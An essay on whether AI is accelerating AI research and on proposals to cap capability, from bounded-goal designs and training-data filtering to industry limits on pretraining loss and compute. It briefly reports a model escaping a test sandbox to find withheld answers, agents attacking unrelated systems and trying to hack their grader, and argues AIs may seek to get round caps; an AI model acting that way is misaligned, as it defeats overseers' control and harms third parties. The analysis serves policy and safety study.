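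Tadepalli disputes the 80% share. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also need compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. Suppose Anthropic doubled both its effective research labour and its research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would be twice as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 46% faster. AI would therefore account for less than half of the acceleration.

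AI may deserve some credit even for the half of the 2026 speed-up that came from extra chips, since those chips were arguably worth buying only because AI had supplied more ideas to test. But this doesn't strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because that half of the speed-up would be unavailable.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

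In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

Both statements can be true. If the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would have slowed progress by 20%, AI that made research 25% more productive would have restored the old pace. AI would then be a major factor in every new model, and the index would still show a straight line. Some of the gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind may also have come after the October report. The index is better evidence than the interview remark because the remark didn't include a number.

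Google DeepMind's straight line is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's doubling. The companies use different indexes, and some of the difference may come from Anthropic's older scores. Anthropic may also really have gained more, perhaps by using AI more heavily or in parts of the work where it helps more. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together would fit an industry in which some laboratories have sped up a lot and others very little. The companies agree that AI now does a great deal of the work, which is the first quantity and some of the second, but they differ on the fourth.

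### Can AI choose the right experiment?

When chips are scarce, a good researcher saves compute by running the right experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. The model being tested, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and this repeats until they have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't score higher by being a better programmer.

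The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task through the same Coder, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model that matches that attempt's score with half the chip time has a compute multiplier of 2.

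Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best multiplier had doubled every 3 months since December 2025 and every 14 months before that. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. If the multiplier held for all of a laboratory's experiments, the effect would be like having 2.3 times as many research chips, and progress would be about 45% faster according to Greenblatt's formula.

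The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. Scores usually rise slowly late in a run, so a small improvement in a model's choices can save many hours of chip time without raising its final score much. The three-month doubling therefore measures how quickly models catch up with the expert, and probably exaggerates how quickly they are becoming better researchers.

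Using a fixed Coder also leaves part of the job untested. Opus 5.5 might write better code than Opus 4.8 does, or come up with ideas that the Coder can't build. Separating the roles made little difference for Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 as Researcher and 0.80 when it did everything itself, but Jaffe and Sherburn ran that comparison for only one model. The test also doesn't cover hundreds of experiments running in parallel or training runs on thousands of chips.

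Real research rarely has a scoring program that shows within minutes whether an idea worked. When the researchers hid the scoring method from the models on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts in the comparison could see their scores, so the models might look better against experts working under the same conditions. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

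None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the models' submissions followed or combined existing recipes, and only 8% of the experts' submissions substantially changed a known component. The tasks could evidently be done well without inventing anything, so the results don't show whether models are less inventive than people.

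Other studies of research judgment are less favourable to AI. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments based on seven papers, and another agent then attempted all the experiments. AI judges found 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke couldn't show that they matched it more often than always picking the first experiment on the list would.

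*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish in 2026. The AI agents found many of the directions that people worked on but were much worse at finding the same concrete approaches. Making a group of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap, which fits the earlier point that copies tend to have the same weaknesses. However, the study measures agreement with human researchers, so a better idea that no human thought of would count as a miss.

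### A loop or a tool

A single estimate of 1.9 is consistent with both a useful tool that doubles the pace of research once and a self-sustaining loop that keeps raising it. Several other observations could distinguish the two.

| What to observe | Expected from a self-sustaining loop | Expected from a useful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement over several model generations | Keeps rising, for example to 2, 3 and then 5 times the old rate | Rises once and levels off |
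| Progress with staff and research chips held fixed | Speeds up | Slows as ideas get harder to find |
| Work that AI does without people | Includes the most important parts of model training | Mostly coding, tuning and small experiments |
| Kind of task on which models improve faster | Includes work with slow or unclear feedback | Mainly tasks that a computer can grade |

On the third row, the evidence still suggests that AI is a tool. METR understands that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it may do so soon. On the fourth row, METR measured only well-specified tasks. Judging the first row will take several more generations of models. No laboratory has published the test in the second row, and companies that are buying chips as fast as they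 can are unlikely to run it unintentionally.

A company could get a quicker answer by giving its newest model to some research teams and the previous model to similar teams with the same number of chips. It could then repeat the comparison with every new generation. If the newest model made research 20% faster, the next a further 30% and the one after that a further 45%, each generation would be helping more than the last, as a feedback loop requires. If the gains were 20%, 10% and 5%, AI would still be valuable, but each generation would add less than the last. The companies already have the models, teams and chips for this trial, and the evaluators now working inside them could check the results.

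## Building a system that stays at human level

If AI research doesn't stall at human level, a developer could still build a system meant to stay there by giving it a capability cap, a deliberate upper limit on its abilities. Researchers have proposed limiting the hardware a system runs on, the tasks it performs, what it can learn in use, how hard it pursues a goal, and what it learns in training. None of these measures limits general ability directly, because nobody knows how to set it to a chosen level.

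### Artificial Stupidity

Programmers have long made machines perform worse on purpose. Turing pointed out in 1950 that a machine posing as a person would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Opponents in video games miss their first shot to give the player time to react, and Google's phone assistant Duplex said "uh" while booking an appointment. These systems only hide what they can do. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes removing the ability itself by giving a general AI roughly the resources of a human brain, or fewer, so that it is at most as capable as an average person.

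| Resource | Estimate for the brain | Proposed limit for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10^15 bits | About 10 megabits; more than 10 gigabits is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to items in storage |
| Taking in a complex image | Up to 100 milliseconds | A built-in delay |
| Making a choice | Time grows with the information in the choice | The same rule |
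| Operations per second | At most 10^17 | No more than the brain |
| Clock speed | Rhythms of 5 to 80 cycles a second | No figure |

Under the rule for choices, picking one of 64 equally likely options (6 bits) would take twice as long as picking one of 8 (3 bits). The table doesn't include a limit on clock speed because an ordinary computer running at the brain's rhythm probably couldn't think in real time.

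The storage limit is by far the strictest. Ten megabits is 1.25 megabytes, about the text of two novels. Trazzi and Yampolskiy take the figure from Turing, but he seems to have meant only that engineers could already build a store of that size. He thought a convincing machine might need up to a billion bits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy set the upper limit at 10 gigabits because an AI with more could keep an offline copy of Wikipedia. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up more than 2,000 times the upper limit. Nothing built with today's methods has come close to human-level ability in 10 megabits, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a system this constrained might not be generally intelligent.

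They also admit that hardware limits prevent only speed superintelligence. Evolution didn't make the brain's methods as efficient as possible, so an AI could think better with the same number of operations. They therefore add software limits. The AI must not rewrite its own code, which developers could encrypt, and it must not be able to erase the logs of its actions. They argue that it couldn't talk people into lifting these restrictions because it would be no more persuasive than a human, but ordinary people often talk others into breaking rules.

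The last safeguard Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose is to give the AI 14 human biases. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take, is supposed to stop the AI from planning a successful takeover. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how closely people are watching. But these biases don't always prevent takeovers, since people have all 14 and some people have carried out coups. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of the biases lead to irrational behaviour. An AI with the planning fallacy would also be bad at scheduling building work, and confirmation bias would make it hold on to harmful beliefs as well as helpful ones.

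Copying human limits exactly would be very hard. A developer would have to specify which questions a person can answer in a given time and which mistakes they would make. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that this is at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for human in any conversation. Developers also lack the data to do it. In 2020, Trazzi and Yampolskiy called for a standard collection of measurements of human limits because none existed.

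### Tools in place of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes limiting each system's purpose by using a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, instead of one general agent. For example, a hospital could use one service to translate letters, another to read scans and a third to plan shifts. The translation service has no further goal once it returns the translation, and people decide which services to use and how to connect them.

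A system limited to one task isn't necessarily limited in ability. Drexler's example of a safe service is translation, which he thinks could become superintelligent. He expects services in general to reach that level, including the service of developing new services. A service may also need broad knowledge, since translating chemistry papers well requires knowing a good deal of chemistry. His proposal is therefore a way to go past human level without building an agent with wide-ranging goals of its own.

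Since 2019, the leading developers have mostly built general models. A company that wants a translation tool can tell a general model to translate and block other requests. The instructions and the surrounding software then limit what the tool does, and anyone who gets past them can use all of the model's abilities.

### Frozen weights

Developers already limit most current models in one way by freezing their weights before release, so a model starts every job with the same skills. AlphaGo Zero could not have improved with frozen weights.

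A model can still learn during a job when its weights are frozen. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with games that have no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track them. Its weights did not change, yet it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

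Any notes a model saves remain after the job ends, and other copies can read them. Whether a model stays frozen also depends on who has its weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in November 2026, and anyone with enough hardware can continue training them.

### Goals that ask for "good enough"

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually settle for an option that is good enough rather than look for the best one, because they have limited time and brainpower. A developer could build an AI to do the same. For example, an AI told to earn $10,000 can stop once it has earned that amount, whereas an AI told to earn as much money as possible always has a reason to do more.

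The wording of such a goal matters. If the AI maximises its chance of having earned $10,000, it can always raise that chance a little by checking the account again, earning a reserve or guarding against theft. If it accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it will stop earlier, but a plan to take over a bank may also qualify, because the threshold only excludes plans that are too unlikely to succeed.

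Jessica Taylor, an AI-safety researcher, proposed a remedy in her 2016 paper *Quantilizers*. The AI ranks the plans that people might choose by how well they would work, then picks at random from the best tenth, weighted by how often people would choose each one. The AI is therefore at most ten times as likely as a person to choose any given plan. If one person in a million would try to take over the bank, the AI does so at most once in 100,000 tries. On average, its results match the best tenth of human attempts, so this rule comes closer than the others to capping the AI's performance within the human range.

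The rule works only if the AI chooses a whole plan at once. If it chooses each of 20 steps separately from the best tenth, a sequence of steps can become up to 10^20 times as likely as it is among people, and the AI can do things no person would do. The developer also needs an accurate model of what people would do. And the developer can make the AI stronger at any time by replacing the best tenth with the best thousandth.

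### Moonshot's missing hacking lessons

Developers can also try to keep a particular skill out of a model by leaving the relevant material out of its training. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had seen its model get steadily better at exploiting security flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

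Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on everything. In each task, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The programs included the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

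Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered training still raised K3's score by 47.7 points, compared with the 57.2 that the full training would have added, so the filter prevented only about a sixth of the gain. This is probably because hacking is mostly programming. A model that can repair code can often find ways to break it, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining.

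Moonshot's aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), not to hold the model at human level. By that standard, the filter made a difference. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, above the released K3.1 Pro but below the unfiltered version.

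Government tests also suggest that the released model is good at hacking. In July, British and American testers had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5, according to the American standards agency NIST. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as a closed model Anthropic had released in June, although neither completed the hardest network. The tests differ, so they don't measure how much Kimi improved between versions, but they show that a model can have its hacking training removed and still match what the best closed models could do about half a year earlier.

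A stricter filter would remove more of the skill. Filtering out all programming would probably make the model a poor hacker, but few of Moonshot's customers would then want it.

### One model, many levels

Moonshot's test gave the model three attempts at each task, and the model would probably have scored lower with only one. Every score depends on the model's set-up as well as the model itself, including how long it can reason, which tools it has and how it keeps notes. A trained model therefore has no single level of ability that a developer could cap.

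In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools, prompting it better, and having it produce several answers and choose one. They estimated that most of these improvements helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. When an improvement needed further training, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

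Developers now build many of those methods into their models, but the set-up still matters. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the other, an adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
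| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All eight scores come from the same model. In the standard set-up, more reasoning even lowered the cost of the test, from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at maximum, because the model needed fewer moves to finish a game. The gap between set-ups remained in a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in an adapted one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

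People can solve all the games. An inspector who tested GPT-6 Astra at medium effort in the standard set-up would report that it was well below human level. A customer with the adapter could then use it to outplay most people. To keep a system at human level, a developer would have to cap its performance in the best set-up anyone will find, including any found after release.

Keeping a system at human level requires a safety margin. If later improvements have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, the developer has to stop training at a fifth to a twentieth of the compute that would reach human level. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, so this means stopping about 8 to 16 months early. At release, the system would look clearly worse than a person.

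An AI can also use a simple tool to get around a limit on one skill. The AI in Yampolskiy's thought experiment can't multiply 317 by 913, but it could with a calculator.

### A general learner can look things up

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that meets this definition can learn to hack even if its training left hacking out, just as an intelligent adult can, and it could also learn chemistry or AI research. A chess program can't learn any of these. The ability to learn new skills makes a system general, so a developer who removes that ability is left with a narrow tool.

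Users can supply the missing material. K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, which is enough for seven or eight books on computer security. This might restore only part of the lost skill, because the model would be reading about attacks rather than practising them. But people who have the weights can also train the model on attacks.

A system may even find withheld material without help. Constantin reports that in August the model K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and found online the benchmark answers its testers had withheld.

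### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a general reason to expect such behaviour in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His argument, as far as it concerns capability caps, runs as follows:

1. A system has a goal and chooses whatever actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Better reasoning, more computing power and more money help with almost any goal.
3. The system therefore has a reason to acquire them, even if nobody told it to.
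4. A cap makes the goal harder to reach, so the system also has a reason to get round the cap.

A system can have a reason to acquire more computers even without ambition or a wish for freedom. For example, a chess-playing system whose only goal is to win would win more often with more computers.

The argument assumes that the system chooses actions for their effects in the world. A program that translates whatever text it receives may not do this. The argument also assumes that the system knows it could become more capable, has some way to do so, and has no other goal or rule that outweighs the benefit.

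The goal must also be big enough to justify the time spent gaining extra ability. Suppose a system could double its speed by spending three days improving itself. A job that would otherwise take *T* days then takes 3 + *T*/2 days, which is less than *T* only if the job is longer than six days. A system with an afternoon's work has no reason to begin the upgrade, while one whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible over the next century should begin at once. Short tasks with clear endings therefore remove much of the incentive, but not when extra ability takes little effort to gain, such as when a quick search would find the answers.

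Many people who worry about advanced AI hold that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler uses this premise to argue against Omohundro's conclusion. If the premise is true, high intelligence can also go with goals that give a system no reason to seek power or improve itself. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals do give such a reason, but he thinks that systems with bounded goals could provide every service people want.

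Both can be right, since Omohundro describes what happens with open-ended goals and Drexler describes how to avoid such goals. The outcome depends on which kind of system developers build. Agents that work for weeks on loosely described projects fit Omohundro's assumptions much better than a translation service does, and a human-level replacement for an office worker would be such an agent.

### What a leaky cap is good for

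A cap that eventually fails can still give defenders more time. AISI estimated in July that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If filtering keeps that gap a few months wider, software companies have a few more months to repair flaws before anyone can download a model that exploits them.

Several weak limits also work better in combination. A model that wasn't trained on hacking can still learn about it by reading, unless it has no internet access and its operator blocks such material. A model with frozen weights can still keep what it learns in notes, unless the operator deletes them after every job.

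Many uses don't need anything beyond human level. A clerk's assistant as good as a competent clerk is already valuable, and so is a tool that can only translate. Speed often matters little. If a report is due in the morning, a system that works through the night at human pace will finish it in time. For work like this, a customer might not notice a cap.

People lose much more by keeping AI at human level when they want it to do what they can't. A system held at the level of a median person, or even a median mathematician, would not have proved that VP ≠ VNP. Limits on dangerous skills also take away useful ones. Moonshot points out that open models can help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, and the filter presumably makes K3.1 Pro worse at these checks as well as at attacks. Vinge expected people to prefer unrestricted rivals for reasons like these.

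A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can reduce this drawback. It can offer the full system to a hospital or a mathematics department and a restricted one to everyone else, and it can tighten the limits when someone finds a better set-up. Moonshot can't do this for copies of K3.1 Pro that others have downloaded, because nobody can recall published weights.

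## Limiting capability across laboratories and countries

A developer can limit its own model's capability, but its competitors don't have to do the same. In autumn 2026, leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss limits that every laboratory would accept. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would promise not to exceed a common limit until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on shared tests and ways to check one another's safety claims.

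Pachocki wants to set the limit mainly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over the text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens.

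Stanciuc reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

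Loss has remained a useful measure of capability while many benchmarks have become too easy. It may also be a better basis for a limit than compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers loss because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A cap on loss would catch those gains, which a cap on compute would miss.

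Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and they wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

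These limits would be above human level. Altman and Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and their proposal is about how far it may exceed people. A laboratory could follow every rule they suggest and still build a superintelligence. Companies would have to give up much more under a limit at human level, so they would have a stronger reason to break it.

### Same loss, different abilities

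Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone has three drawbacks as a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the models Kaplan compares. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

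| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | About the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. If the laboratories had agreed to ban models with a loss below 0.89, they would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

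The second drawback is that developers can manipulate perplexity, for example by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors who read the training code and data would notice this trick. They could also give a suspect model a little extra training to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. But some changes would be hard to classify as manipulation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which a developer may do for legitimate reasons.

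The third drawback Kaplan identifies is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Models can sometimes score highly in this training by cheating. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them.

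Larsen and colleagues think that post-training alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build more capable AI without breaking the limit on loss. They still support the limit, provided an independent body judges compliance, because an incomplete rule would slow progress somewhat and the companies could add to it later.

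Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this exchange may suggest. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress after pretraining. He noted that nobody knows how low loss can go. It can't fall to zero, because even a perfect model can't predict which of two equally good names a programmer will choose. Near the minimum, a small drop in loss might bring a large gain in ability. Kaplan wants to add measures of general capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is probably the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, but estimates of it still vary widely.

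### How long a compute cap lasts

Governments could instead ban training runs that use more than a certain number of operations. Inspectors can estimate how many operations a run used from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Companies can't change this estimate by altering a test.

A compute cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes *C* operations to train today and that the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year. If the cap is *C*/*m*, developers reach the ability without breaking the rule after log *m* / log *f* years. Genewein and colleagues' two estimates of algorithmic progress, threefold and sixfold a year, give these times:

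| Cap, as a share of today's requirement | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 5 months |
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Each tenfold tightening of the cap adds the same delay. To keep the ability out of reach for good, a government would have to lower the cap threefold or sixfold every year, banning training runs that were legal the year before.

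Improvements to finished models use up some of the margin immediately. In Davidson and colleagues' review, a common gain was equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute. If developers achieve that gain on a model trained with a tenth of the required compute, only a factor of two is left, and the cap lasts about 8 months instead of 2.1 years.

Choosing the level of the cap is also difficult. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the state of the art. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. A cap at that level would have allowed most of Anthropic's progress in 2026.

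### Limiting the research itself

A compute cap would last longer if algorithms improved more slowly, so some proposals also limit AI research. Under Greenblatt's formula for the pace of software progress, if a company had to cut its research compute to a tenth but kept the same research labour, progress would slow to about 35% of its former pace. The cap at a tenth of today's requirement would then last 5.9 years instead of 2.1, or 3.6 years instead of 1.3.

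To enforce such a limit, someone has to decide which work counts as research that makes AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three conditions for a definition:

1. Cutting the compute spent on these activities should slow AI progress substantially.
2. Companies should not be able to escape the limit by renaming or rearranging their work.
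3. Experts should mostly agree on what falls under the definition.

A rule that covered everything an AI company does would meet all three, but it would also restrict safety research and outsiders' use of the models, which helps the public learn what AI can do. Westover and Sheffield therefore propose a narrower definition that still counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. They treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This is practical, since inspectors can't monitor every laptop, but it lets a researcher develop an important idea and test a first version with little compute. The limit would take effect only when the company tried to confirm that the idea works in large models.

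Inspectors would need much more access for this than for a cap on training. They would have to know what each large group of chips is doing and often why, since the same programming exercises, for instance, could help a company build a better product for accountants or a better AI researcher. Companies will be reluctant to show such details to outsiders who might pass them to competitors, and governments will be even more reluctant to show them to a rival state.

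### The cost of stopping first

Each company has a reason to continue even if its leaders would prefer everyone to slow down. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's comment that this is "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it by waiting six weeks. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

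Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends and attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. If each generation of models takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it at most 16% longer. A wait of 60 to 90 days could make it 67% to 100% longer, which would seriously slow a feedback loop. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

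Competition law may also prevent companies from slowing down together, since it normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A pause agreed among today's leaders could protect their lead. That risk is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write and enforce the rules, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

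Governments have similar incentives. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Amodei also argues that the US can restrain China through measures such as tighter chip controls, and that it has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees. That argument works for a delay of months, but a permanent halt by the US alone would eventually use up any lead.

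### Followers and hidden models

The best open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. If the leading companies stopped while everyone else continued at the same pace, anyone could soon download a model as good as today's best closed systems.

But followers may not be able to keep up that pace without the leaders. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is much cheaper than working out how to build the stronger model. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

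In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese progress would slow soon after American progress did. If the other two are right, Chinese developers would probably catch up more slowly than before and could then overtake American ones.

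A limit on what companies may release would also miss the models they keep for themselves. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. An unreleased model can still write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Any limit meant to prevent an intelligence explosion therefore has to cover training and internal use, which outsiders see less of than public releases.

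### Chips, buildings and two pauses

Chips are the best reason to think governments could enforce a limit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. A government that controls what those companies sell, and to whom, doesn't need to find every programmer who might train a model. Chips are also easier to count than ideas, and they can't be copied like files.

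Large data centres are hard to hide as well. One that draws hundreds of megawatts needs its own substations and large cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. But a single training run may need much less power. An H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so about 29,000 of them could complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts. If the number of operations required fell threefold a year, fewer than 10,000 chips would be enough a year later. Looking for huge buildings would therefore work less well every year, and inspectors would have to track chips from the factory.

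The evidence that AI research depends on computing power for experiments also supports limiting chips. If a million AI researchers can achieve little without experiments, taking away chips slows them even when nobody can inspect their ideas. For example, the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. If researchers can make substantial progress with only a few chips, however, the same limits would have less effect.

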